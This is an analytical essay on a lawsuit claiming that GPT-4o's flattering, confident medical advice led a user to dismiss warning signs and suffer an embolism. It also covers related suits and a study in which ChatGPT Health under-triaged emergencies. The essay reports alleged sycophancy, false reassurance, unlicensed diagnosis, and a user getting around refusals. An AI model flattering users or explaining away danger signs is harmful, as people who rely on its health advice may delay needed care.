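In California, medical causation has to be more likely than not. In Dumas v. Cooney (1991), an appeals court refused to award damages for a lost chance of a better outcome when that chance fell short of this standard. For example, if earlier treatment would have given Winters a 40% chance of avoiding the massive embolism, he would get nothing for that lost chance, rather than 40% of his losses.

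A series of fairly likely steps can also be unlikely as a whole. A juror might think there was a 70% chance that Winters would have gone to a doctor, a 70% chance that the doctor would then have found the clots, and a 70% chance that treatment would have worked. If those chances are independent, the probability of all three is only about 34%. Jurors rarely do this calculation themselves, but OpenAI's experts may present it to them.

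Even if he had gone to a hospital the night before the embolism, treatment would have had little time to work. Blood thinners don't dissolve a clot quickly, so it might still have reached his lungs. But he would have been in a hospital when it did, which could have reduced the damage. Advice to see a doctor in mid-June would have left more time, but he had fewer warning signs of a clot then.

The lawyers can instead argue that ChatGPT helped cause the clots by keeping him in the recliner. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law firm's analysis of the case, describes the doctors as attributing the embolism to immobility "from following the chatbot's advice". The complaint describes them as attributing it to immobility, but not as linking the immobility to the chatbot. His dizziness alone might have kept him in the recliner for much of that time, so his lawyers need evidence that ChatGPT's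 praise and recovery plans kept him there longer than his symptoms would have. A doctor who thought he had dysautonomia might also have told him to rest, though probably with advice to keep moving his legs.

For the design claims, Winters has to link his injury to a defect in GPT-4o, not just to its advice. If GPT-4o would have given the same answer without memory, flattery or a warm tone, he would have to argue that its poor medical judgment was itself the defect.

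### How much of the fault is his own?

A California jury can find that Winters was partly to blame and still award him money. Under comparative fault, the jury divides responsibility by percentage and reduces his damages by his share. This rule applies to strict liability as well as negligence.

Other people's fault can also reduce what OpenAI pays. Suppose a jury finds $1 million in financial losses and $1 million in pain and suffering, and assigns 50% of the fault to OpenAI, 40% to Winters and 10% to the emergency crew. OpenAI could have to pay $600,000 of the financial losses, which is all but Winters's share. For pain and suffering, it would owe only its own 50% share, or $500,000.

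A jury may well fault Winters for ignoring the people who told him to get care. But if it believes ChatGPT encouraged him to discount their advice, it might find OpenAI partly responsible for his poor judgment. It might also be more forgiving because he was frightened and often dizzy.

In the Raine case, OpenAI blamed the teenager's death at least partly on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to PC Gamer. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

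This defense would be weaker against Winters. OpenAI prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, but asking about dizziness was an ordinary use that the company knew about and later promoted. OpenAI would struggle to call that use unforeseeable, because it said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people ask health questions every week. It could more reasonably argue that Winters was careless to rely on the answers for so long. Nelson's case falls in between, because he asked about drugs and sometimes worked around refusals.

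Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has also barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that no employee told GPT-4o to call groin pain harmless, though a court may still have to decide whether the law applies to an injury from 2025. The law still allows OpenAI to dispute causation and foreseeability and to blame other people, the defenses it seems most likely to use.

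### Are a chatbot's words a product?

The most important precedent for OpenAI is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after they consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and then picked and ate wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court applying California law ruled that strict liability covers a book's physical pages and binding but not the ideas in it. It also ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

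The similarity is obvious. Winters also read something false about his health, relied on it and nearly died.

The court made an exception that could help him. Other judges had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. The court in the mushroom case accepted this distinction and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. ChatGPT's answers are text, like the book, but it produces them from a user's blood pressure readings and lab results, which is closer to what an instrument does. The ruling on the publisher's duty is also less useful to OpenAI in the negligence claims, because OpenAI made the system that wrote the answers, whereas Putnam published a book that other people had written.

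The best-known chatbot ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims proceed. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the ruling extends the reasoning of the federal social media cases, where the court looked at what a feature does and how the company designed it.

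Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. A failure to check users' ages, for example, is a defect that exists before anyone types anything. The distinction could matter a great deal to Winters, because the harm in his case came through what ChatGPT wrote. His lawyers will say that sycophancy, memory and the lack of emergency safeguards are features of the app that led to those words. OpenAI will say that he is suing over bad information, as the people who ate the mushrooms did.

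Her ruling also doesn't bind a California judge. She was a federal trial judge in Florida deciding only whether the case could continue. The newsletter scenarica points out that Character.AI then settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

### Free speech and Section 230

Character.AI had also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Conway replied that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reports. She said only that she wasn't prepared to call the output speech at that stage, and she let the company assert its users' right to receive information. Some accounts wrongly treat her reply as a ruling that chatbot output is not protected speech.

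That right is OpenAI's better argument. If every wrong answer could lead to a lawsuit, AI companies might refuse medical questions altogether, and many people would lose useful information. But free speech has never given doctors a general defense to malpractice. A doctor who carelessly tells a patient that a dangerous symptom is harmless can't avoid liability on the ground that the mistake was speech. Winters will argue that his conversations were much closer to a consultation than to a book written for the public. According to scenarica, OpenAI has so far answered him by citing its terms of service, not the First Amendment.

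Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people usually can't sue a social network over a stranger's post. OpenAI raised it in the Raine case, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*.

The defense looks weak here because ChatGPT, rather than a third party, wrote the messages to Winters. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers derive from text that other people wrote, but a company loses the protection if it helps create the content, even in part. ChatGPT composed new text about Winters's body, including "Another minor piece of the long story." Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the law's main authors, have both said they don't think it covers generative AI.

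Social media companies have a stronger claim to Section 230 because they host other people's posts, but they have had trouble using it against complaints about design. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a California state judge again rejected the defense in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial.

Garcia doesn't settle the Section 230 question for chatbots. Character.AI didn't raise that defense in its motion to dismiss, although ArentFox Schiff lists it among the defenses Conway rejected.

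### The ChatGPT cases in court

The California suits against OpenAI have so far produced more rulings about procedure than about liability. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve of them without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product (San Francisco County Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, while Raine's father and First County Bank, a plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to manage them, which prevented OpenAI from pursuing challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

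ArentFox Schiff says the court has since added Winters's case to the group. The original twelve cases are mainly about psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A decision about suicide or delusion might not fully address a missed diagnosis, and Winters's medical evidence will be specific to his case.

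In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while a related case continued in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found that the state case wouldn't resolve all the claims. The ruling addressed only whether both cases could proceed at once.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, and they include dangerous medical advice among the harms. A state can win a case about misleading consumers without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular person's embolism, so these suits could succeed even if Winters's fails. They could also uncover internal documents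 that help him.

### The claims about Altman and mental privacy

Winters also sues Altman personally for negligent undertaking, a rule under which someone who takes over another's safety duty can be liable for performing it carelessly. The lawyers allege that Altman took over the testing of GPT-4o from the OpenAI teams responsible for it so that the company could launch one day before a competitor, and that he cut months of work to days. According to the complaint, the rush also affected the Model Spec, in which OpenAI reduced the number of completely banned topics to two.

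Being chief executive doesn't make Altman liable for everything OpenAI does, so the lawyers need evidence of his own decisions. They make some of the central allegations "on information and belief", which means they don't yet have direct proof. They also have to connect a decision from May 2024 with advice that ChatGPT gave in June and July 2025, after OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times. OpenAI had more than a year to find and fix anything the first tests missed, which makes the company look worse but weakens the connection to Altman's decision.

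The privacy claim is more unusual. California's constitution protects privacy against companies as well as the government, and Winters says ChatGPT invaded his mind by manipulating his thoughts about his illness. His lawyers quote a 1986 decision in which the state's Supreme Court called the mind the "quintessential zone" of human privacy. That case was about employers making workers take lie detector tests. Unlike those workers, who were trying to keep their thoughts to themselves, Winters chose to share his and objects to how ChatGPT influenced them.

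ArentFox Schiff considers this theory "rooted in established privacy doctrine", but accepting it would greatly extend that doctrine. Advertisers, preachers and friends also try to change how people think, so a court would need a way to distinguish unlawful manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and the complaint doesn't include a clear one. Winters's best argument is probably that ChatGPT used private details he had given it, including his faith, to make its advice more convincing. Still, the claim adds little to his case if he can prove negligence, and a judge may well dismiss it.

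### Errors in the complaint

The lawyers seem to have adapted parts of the complaint from cases in which someone died. In most of the claims they cite California's survival statutes, which let a dead person's representative continue that person's case, but Winters is alive and can sue in his own name. They also ask for damages for "successors-in-interest" and mention a "fatal injury". They describe OpenAI as selling ChatGPT throughout "Canada and the United States", instead of California as in the matching paragraphs, and they call Jan Leike "Jen".

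In the list of requests at the end, the lawyers ask for damages on the first four claims and then label the Unfair Competition Law claim, which is the sixth, as the fifth. The list therefore contains no specific request for damages on the fifth, seventh and eighth claims. This should be easy to correct, because the lawyers request damages in the text of each of those claims.

California exempts some unlicensed practitioners from its medical licensing law if they avoid certain dangerous acts, such as willfully diagnosing and treating people in ways that risk serious harm. The lawyers want to show that OpenAI doesn't qualify for the exemption, but in one sentence they write that it "did not" do these things, which is the opposite of what they need to show.

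Judges usually let plaintiffs fix mistakes like these, but the error about where Winters was hurt could have larger consequences. The lawyers say the injury happened in California, but Winters lives in Florida, and his last church was in North Carolina, where he was apparently still preaching in June 2025. A California court normally applies its own state's law, but OpenAI could argue that another state has a stronger interest in the case.

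The difference could decide the outcome. In Florida, a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault generally gets nothing. North Carolina doesn't allow strict liability in product cases, and even a small share of fault can defeat a negligence claim there. Winters's lawyers can reply that OpenAI designed GPT-4o in California and chose California law in its own terms of use. They will need to establish where he was that summer, because a finding that he was 10% to blame would reduce his damages by a tenth under California law and could eliminate them under North Carolina's.

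## The claim that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license

Winters's fifth claim is that OpenAI practiced medicine without a license, and that a court should therefore presume the company was careless. The other plaintiffs make much the same argument. If courts accept it, the plaintiffs won't have to prove what a careful AI company would have done. But they rely on a licensing law that predates AI and on a newer law that took effect months after Winters's embolism and Nelson's death.

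### What the two statutes forbid

California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* makes it a crime to practice medicine without a license. It applies to anyone unlicensed who practices or advertises any way of "treating the sick or afflicted in this state", or who diagnoses, treats or prescribes for a physical or mental condition. Diagnosing someone without a license can break this law even if the person doing it never claims to be a doctor. The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, time in jail or prison, or both.

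Since January 1, 2026, the newer law, *Business and Professions Code section 4999.9*, has prohibited any "term, letter, or phrase" in an AI system's advertising or functionality that implies its advice comes from a licensed human. It also lets the state enforce its existing limits on professional titles against companies that develop or deploy AI. The health licensing boards enforce the law, and each prohibited use is a separate violation. A chatbot that signs its messages "Dr. Lee, M.D." would clearly break the law, but giving terrible advice under its own name might not.

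### How a broken statute can prove carelessness

The plaintiffs connect these statutes to their injuries through negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety statute creates a presumption of carelessness. *Evidence Code section 669* sets out four elements: a violation, an injury it caused, a kind of harm the statute was designed to prevent, and a victim from the group it protects. The jury normally decides the first two and the judge decides the others, according to California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (Judicial Council of California, 2025).

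The kind of harm is the easiest element for Winters. States license doctors largely so that untrained people don't miss serious illnesses.

Winters also seems to fit easily within the protected group, which his lawyers define as members of the public who seek or receive medical care. But section 2052 refers to treating the sick "in this state", and Winters was apparently outside California that summer. Medical boards usually consider medicine to be practiced where the patient is. His lawyers can answer that OpenAI runs ChatGPT from San Francisco, and that the words "in this state" don't appear in the part of the sentence about diagnosing. Nelson's parents don't face this objection because he died in San Jose.

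Causation is harder to prove, even apart from whether Winters would have gone to a doctor. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), a patient said that an unlicensed chiropractor had paralyzed her. New York's highest court ruled that his lack of a license didn't show that he had treated her carelessly. OpenAI can similarly argue that the lack of a license didn't cause the harm, because the advice to stay in the recliner would have been just as harmful from a licensed doctor.

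The best reply is that OpenAI could never have gotten a license, so obeying the law would have meant not diagnosing Winters at all. He then could not have organized his recovery around a dysautonomia diagnosis from ChatGPT. I find this fairly convincing, although he had been researching his symptoms online since 2022 and might have reached the same diagnosis himself.

If Winters proves all four elements, the jury must find OpenAI negligent unless it finds the violation was excused. In the complaint, Tech Justice Law and its partners say the burden of proof would shift, so OpenAI would have to show it was more likely than not careful. That would help Winters, but only on the question of carelessness. Winters would still have to prove causation under David v. Hernandez (2014), a California appeals court decision. Another decision, Toste v. CalPortland Construction (2016), is slightly more favorable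 to plaintiffs because it describes the burden on causation as shifting too, once the plaintiff shows a "substantial probability" that the violation caused the injury.

OpenAI could rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonably prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. It could cite its work with physicians and the training that led GPT-4o to refer some users to doctors. But under the companion instruction, *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se*, judges should not raise an attempt to comply unless there is evidence of one. To use this defense, OpenAI would have to argue that it tried to obey a law that, in its view, doesn't apply to it.

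A judge may also decline to use section 2052 as the standard of care, or may fold the fifth claim into the other negligence claims, because negligence per se isn't a separate claim in California. The jury could still find OpenAI negligent under ordinary negligence rules.

### Can OpenAI be a "person" practicing medicine?

*Business and Professions Code Section 2032* (2025) defines "person" in the medical licensing law to include corporations and other organizations, but allows only humans to hold a license. OpenAI is therefore a person under this law, but ChatGPT isn't. The plaintiffs should argue that OpenAI practiced medicine through ChatGPT. They mostly do, though the Winters complaint sometimes describes the model itself as the practitioner.

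OpenAI publicly replied to Winters that ChatGPT "is not a doctor". That may help with the claims about warnings, but it is no defense to the claim of unlicensed practice, since that law is aimed at people who aren't doctors. OpenAI's better argument is that nobody at the company diagnosed anyone. No employee read Winters's messages, and a company that sells stethoscopes or medical textbooks isn't practicing medicine.

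The plaintiffs can reply that a stethoscope, unlike ChatGPT, doesn't tell its owner what disease he has. They can add that corporations always act through something, usually employees, and that OpenAI trained the model, ran it and sent its answers to Winters. A court might still hesitate because Section 2052 is a criminal law, and judges tend to resolve real doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favor, even when a plaintiff relies on the law in a civil suit.

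This claim is weaker against Altman. He is plainly a person, but the lawyers don't allege that he gave anyone medical advice. They would probably have to rely on the part of section 2052 that covers aiding someone else's violation, which they don't mention in this claim.

### Where information ends and diagnosis begins

California defines diagnosis broadly. Under *Business and Professions Code section 2038*, it includes any attempt, "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever", to establish whether a person has a physical or mental disorder, even if the service is free. The definition also covers taking someone's blood pressure, and using machines to make a diagnosis and telling the person the conclusion. The Legislature adopted this wording in 1951, before chatbots existed, but it fits one that reads a man's blood pressure figures and tells him he has dysautonomia.

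Taken literally, the definition would also cover every symptom checker on the internet and a friend who looks at a rash and suggests poison ivy. A court will want a narrower rule. In an opinion that quotes older cases, the California Attorney General describes diagnosis as "the recognition of a disease from its symptoms". A court could use this description to distinguish between describing an illness and deciding that a particular person has it.

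Winters's chats fall on both sides of that line. When he asked how SIBO and prostatitis are connected, ChatGPT gave him information he could have found in a book. In October 2024 it listed possible causes of his numb thigh and sent him to a health care provider, which is still closer to information. In June 2025 it told him he had dysautonomia and cited "diagnostic clues". I can only describe that as a diagnosis. Telling him that his groin pain was "not something dangerous" is close to one as well, because ruling out a serious illness is also a conclusion about the patient.

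To argue that ChatGPT prescribed treatment, the plaintiffs can cite *People v. Cantor*, a 1961 case about a hypnotist convicted of practicing without a license. The court quoted an older definition of "prescribe" that includes giving something "as a guide, direction or rule of action", but didn't need to decide whether the hypnotist had done so. Under that definition, ChatGPT's "Ideal Dosing Schedule" for supplements and its advice about Lexapro might count as prescribing. OpenAI will say that prescribing a drug means authorizing a pharmacy to supply it, which ChatGPT can't do.

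The claim fits the other cases to varying degrees. Nelson's questions about getting high weren't requests for treatment, but on his last night he asked about taking Xanax for nausea, and ChatGPT specified a dose. A tapering schedule for a particular epilepsy patient also looks like treatment. Lines's complaint is partly that GPT-4o failed to recognize his delusion as a symptom, and giving a religious explanation instead of a medical one is hard to describe as practicing medicine.

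Winters's lawyers also say ChatGPT practiced psychology without a license by using "clinical empathy" and open-ended questions to change his feelings and behavior. By that standard, many pastors and good friends would also be practicing without a license. The lawyers make this allegation under the UCL, not in the negligence per se claim.

### A chatbot that claims no license

Section 4999.9 fits these cases poorly because it bans terms, letters and phrases, not a confident tone. The lawyers argue that ChatGPT had the "authority and confidence of a medical professional" and used Winters's history as a doctor would, but they quote no message in which it called itself a doctor or implied that a human was writing. Winters also knew he was using a chatbot, as he told the hospital staff.

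The plaintiffs' best answer is that a phrase can imply a license without naming one. "Diagnostic clues" and an offer to work out a dose together are things a doctor says. The plaintiffs can also argue that the Legislature must have been concerned with what chatbots tell people in conversation, because the law covers an AI system's "functionality" as well as its advertising. That is true, but the law's main ban still requires an implication that the advice comes from a "natural person" with a license. The part about existing title limits doesn't mention a natural person, but to rely on it the plaintiffs would have to identify a title that ChatGPT misused.

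The law's history supports the same conclusion. The California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence* describes the law's purpose as protecting consumers from "being misled" by AI in health matters. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill passed its first committee 17–0, had no opposition when it reached its second, and had Kaiser Permanente's support. AI companies would surely have objected to a bill that forbade chatbots from giving personal medical advice.

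### Injuries from before the law took effect

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 11, 2025, months after Nelson's death and Winters's embolism. California courts apply a new law only to later events unless the Legislature clearly intended otherwise, a rule the state's Supreme Court enforced in Evangelatos v. Superior Court (1988). Section 4999.9 contains nothing about earlier conduct.

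The plaintiffs can cite an exception from Western Security Bank v. Superior Court (1997), where the same court held that a law can apply to earlier events if it only clarifies existing rules. They could argue that pretending to have a medical license was already illegal and that the Legislature merely confirmed that AI companies must obey the rule too. But the Board of Psychology describes the bill as creating "new statutes", and the ban on implying that a licensed human is behind the advice looks new. I expect this part of the claim to fail for both Winters and Nelson.

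The woman with epilepsy died in 2026, so timing may not be a problem for her parents. They would still need to find a message in which ChatGPT implied that it was a licensed professional. The plaintiffs' licensing argument depends mostly on Section 2052, which was in force throughout.

### The exemption for practitioners who disclose their status

Under California's Business and Professions Code § 2053.6, unlicensed practitioners, such as those in alternative medicine, qualify for an exemption from the state's licensing law only if they give each client a plain written statement before starting. The statement must disclose that they aren't licensed physicians and that the state doesn't license their services, and it must explain the treatment, the theory behind it and their training. The client must acknowledge this in writing, and the practitioner must keep the acknowledgment for three years.

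OpenAI's terms of use and the line at the bottom of the screen about possible mistakes fall far short of what the exemption requires. The company probably won't claim the exemption anyway, because it would first have to concede that it was providing treatment.

Even full disclosure might not have secured the exemption. Under Business and Professions Code § 2053.5, practitioners lose it if they prescribe controlled substances, recommend stopping a drug that a licensed practitioner prescribed, or willfully diagnose and treat someone in a way that risks serious harm. Xanax is a controlled substance, and a schedule for coming off seizure medicine is advice to stop a prescribed drug. The word "willfully" is the difficulty for Winters, because OpenAI may not have intended any particular diagnosis.

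The exemption is more useful to the plaintiffs as a comparison. A California herbalist must give a client more information about her qualifications than OpenAI gave Winters, and under section 2053.6 the client can still sue her for negligence.

### What the First Amendment allows

OpenAI can raise a free-speech defense specific to licensing laws, because those laws limit who may give certain advice. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* on March 31, 2026, gave that defense a strong precedent. Colorado had banned therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor there, challenged the ban as it applied to her own work, in which she only talks with clients.

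The justices ruled 8–1 that Colorado was regulating her speech according to its viewpoint, and that the lower courts had not examined the law strictly enough. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that her words didn't become conduct just because the state could call them "treatment". The court also refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. States still have more freedom when they require professionals to disclose uncontroversial facts, or when they regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally.

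OpenAI can argue that it has a stronger free-speech defense than most doctors because ChatGPT only produces words, while surgeons operate and psychiatrists prescribe drugs. In 2024, a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for Ronald Hines, a retired Texas veterinarian whom the state had disciplined for advising pet owners online without examining their animals.

But the Colorado ban let counselors express one view and not the opposite one, whereas section 2052 requires a license whether the diagnosis is dysautonomia or a blood clot. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, and that a state's interest in those doesn't automatically let it dictate anyone's point of view. That leaves considerable room for ordinary licensing. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a viewpoint-neutral rule about speech in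 doctors' offices would be a "different and more difficult question". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in dissent, would have given states much more freedom to regulate treatment that consists of talk.

The majority also distinguished malpractice suits, because a patient has to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. This distinction helps Winters's ordinary negligence claims more than his claim of unlicensed practice. For that claim, he would still have to prove an injury, but the presumption would spare him from proving carelessness, one of the requirements that protect speakers in a malpractice suit. OpenAI could argue that he wants the court to presume its speech careless because the speaker had no license.

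Section 4999.9 is easier to defend, since the First Amendment gives little protection to a company that misleads customers about who is advising them. But the plaintiffs have little evidence that OpenAI did so.

*Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, a commentary in Bloomberg Law, predicts a "spate" of further challenges to limits on what professionals can tell patients and clients.

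### Nippon Life's suit over legal advice

OpenAI already faces a similar claim about law. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued it in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT practiced law without a license. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists two other claims, interference with a contract and abuse of the court process.

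Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024. About a year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented this. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and it answered that she was. She fired her lawyers and represented herself. In its complaint against OpenAI, quoted in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Nippon alleges that she prepared 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help. Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Legal.io's *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

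This case resembles Winters. Both users had advice from a professional or from people close to them, asked ChatGPT about the problem, and allegedly became more confident that the advice was wrong.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Nippon Life's lawsuit, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and doesn't practice law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The case was still pending on October 9, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). Kalish notes that Illinois has one law against individuals who practice law without a license and another, from 1917, against corporations that do. Nippon sued under the law for individuals, although the one for corporations is the more obvious fit.

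OpenAI could therefore win in Chicago for a reason that wouldn't help it in San Francisco, because California's medical licensing law covers both individuals and corporations. Winters also has a better claim than Nippon to be someone the law protects. Licensing laws mainly protect patients and clients, and Nippon was neither ChatGPT's client nor the person who relied on its advice. A Chicago ruling that personalized text from a chatbot can count as professional practice would be much more useful to Winters, though a California judge wouldn't have to follow it.

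### State action against chatbots that pose as clinicians

States have mostly pursued chatbots that claim credentials. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation of Meta and Character.AI, saying that chatbots had impersonated licensed mental health professionals and invented qualifications. Section 4999.9 fits these cases best, because a user may believe that a therapist is answering. New York legislators have considered a bill against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, and it would also let injured users sue. California left enforcement to its licensing boards, so Winters has to rely on negligence per se to use the state's law in a private suit.

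Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI therapy itself, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Licensed professionals there can still use AI for support such as scheduling and notes, but a company can't avoid the ban by admitting that its chatbot has no license. OpenAI can cite the Illinois law as one that California's Legislature could have written but didn't. After the Chiles decision, Illinois may have to defend its ban against the argument that chatbot therapy, like Chiles's counseling, consists only of speech.

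## Tests of how ChatGPT Health handles emergencies

Scott Winters never used ChatGPT Health, so his chats can't show that it is dangerous. His lawyers rely instead on *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), in which the product recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies. The study tested it from January 9 to 11, 2026, just after OpenAI announced it. The 52% figure is correct, but it comes from cases of two illnesses, and OpenAI has replaced the underlying model several times since.

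### Sixty cases and 960 answers

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine and made two versions of each. One version described only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as lab results and vital signs. In each of these 60 cases, they varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether something like insurance made care hard to get, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. Each detail had two settings, which made 16 combinations per case and 960 prompts in total. They entered each prompt in a new chat so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones.

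ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately. To set the right answers, one author collected clinical guidelines, and three physicians on the team rated the cases independently. Their agreement was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled on one correct level for half of the cases and accepted two neighboring levels for the rest, the "edge cases".

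The 52% comes from the cases with one correct level:

| Correct level | Cases | Answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 83 | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 9 | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 37 | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 33 | 51.6% |

In all 33 missed emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When people could have stayed home, it often told them to see a doctor but never sent them to the emergency department. In the edge cases it usually chose the less urgent of the two acceptable levels, and only 3 of 480 answers were less urgent than the physicians considered safe.

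### Missed emergencies and wrong answers

ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 64 emergencies (52%). Of all 480 answers in the table, 162 (34%) were wrong, and 33 (7%) were missed emergencies.

Among real users the difference would probably be much larger, because most people who ask about a symptom don't have an emergency. If 1,000 people ask and 10 of them need to go to the hospital immediately, a chatbot that misses five of the 10 and advises everyone else correctly is wrong only 0.5% of the time, but it misses half of the emergencies. OpenAI therefore can't rebut the study with a high overall accuracy figure. The 52% also doesn't support a claim by the plaintiffs that half of ChatGPT's health advice is wrong.

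### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The 64 emergency answers were about two cases, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each presented with and without test findings. ChatGPT Health got the asthma attack wrong in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis wrong in 5 of 32. Versions of each case varied details such as the patient's race or insurance, so the 64 answers provide much less evidence than answers about 64 different illnesses would.

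The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who was wheezing after using his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one version, his blood also contained slightly too much carbon dioxide. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health called the raised level "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then played it down, partly because the man could still speak in full sentences.

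In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat so fast that acids build up in the blood. The condition can kill within days or even hours. ChatGPT Health identified it but sometimes called it early or mild and recommended seeing a doctor later.

In both mistakes, ChatGPT explained away a warning sign, as Winters alleges it did in his case. But his suit concerns GPT-4o, and the study used a version of ChatGPT Health that ran on GPT-5 mini, so the resemblance doesn't establish a common cause.

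The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 answers. Adding these answers to the original 64 would lower the rate of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is the true rate for patients. The results suggest that ChatGPT Health was good at recognizing textbook emergencies but worse when the danger was that an illness would progress. That weakness is worrying for someone like Winters, whose symptoms developed over weeks.

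### When more data gives false reassurance

OpenAI promotes ChatGPT Health partly by saying it can give better answers when it has a person's health data. The study supports this for mild illness. In cases with one correct level, adding test findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, or 56 more correct answers out of 240. Of those 56, 39 were for people who could safely stay home.

ChatGPT Health showed no such improvement in emergencies. It missed 18 of 32 when the prompt included findings and 15 of 32 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. All five ketoacidosis mistakes came when the prompt included lab results. In one, it described the patient's potassium and creatinine as reassuring because they were "currently okay", although his other results showed ketoacidosis. The test used findings typed into the chat, not the connected records that OpenAI now offers, but those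 records could mislead a model in the same way.

ChatGPT Health also changed its recommendation more often when the patient passed on a friend's or relative's view, in 32 of 240 edge-case answers compared with 8 of 240 without one. Just over half of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care. The effect wasn't significant in cases with one correct level of care. Winters's church was telling him to go to the hospital, so the closest parallel in his case is the emergency crew's judgment on June 8 that he was stable, if he told ChatGPT about it.

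The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex but couldn't rule out a meaningful one. The difference in under-triage between Black and white patients could plausibly have been from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher.

### The crisis banner

When ChatGPT Health detects a risk of suicide, it can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 crisis line. The researchers tested this with seven scenarios, again with and without medical findings. The banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 cases and was absent from all 160 answers in the other 10.

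One scenario involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when he described only his symptoms and in none of 16 when he added normal lab results. Normal lab results don't make someone less suicidal, so the difference looks like a fault in the detection system. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought of a method than for patients who had, although having a method in mind usually signals greater danger.

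OpenAI has since published tests of its models on simulated self-harm conversations. It scores the models' replies, not whether the banner appears. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on that test. OpenAI said it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with users. The later GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol.

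### How Winters's lawyers describe the study

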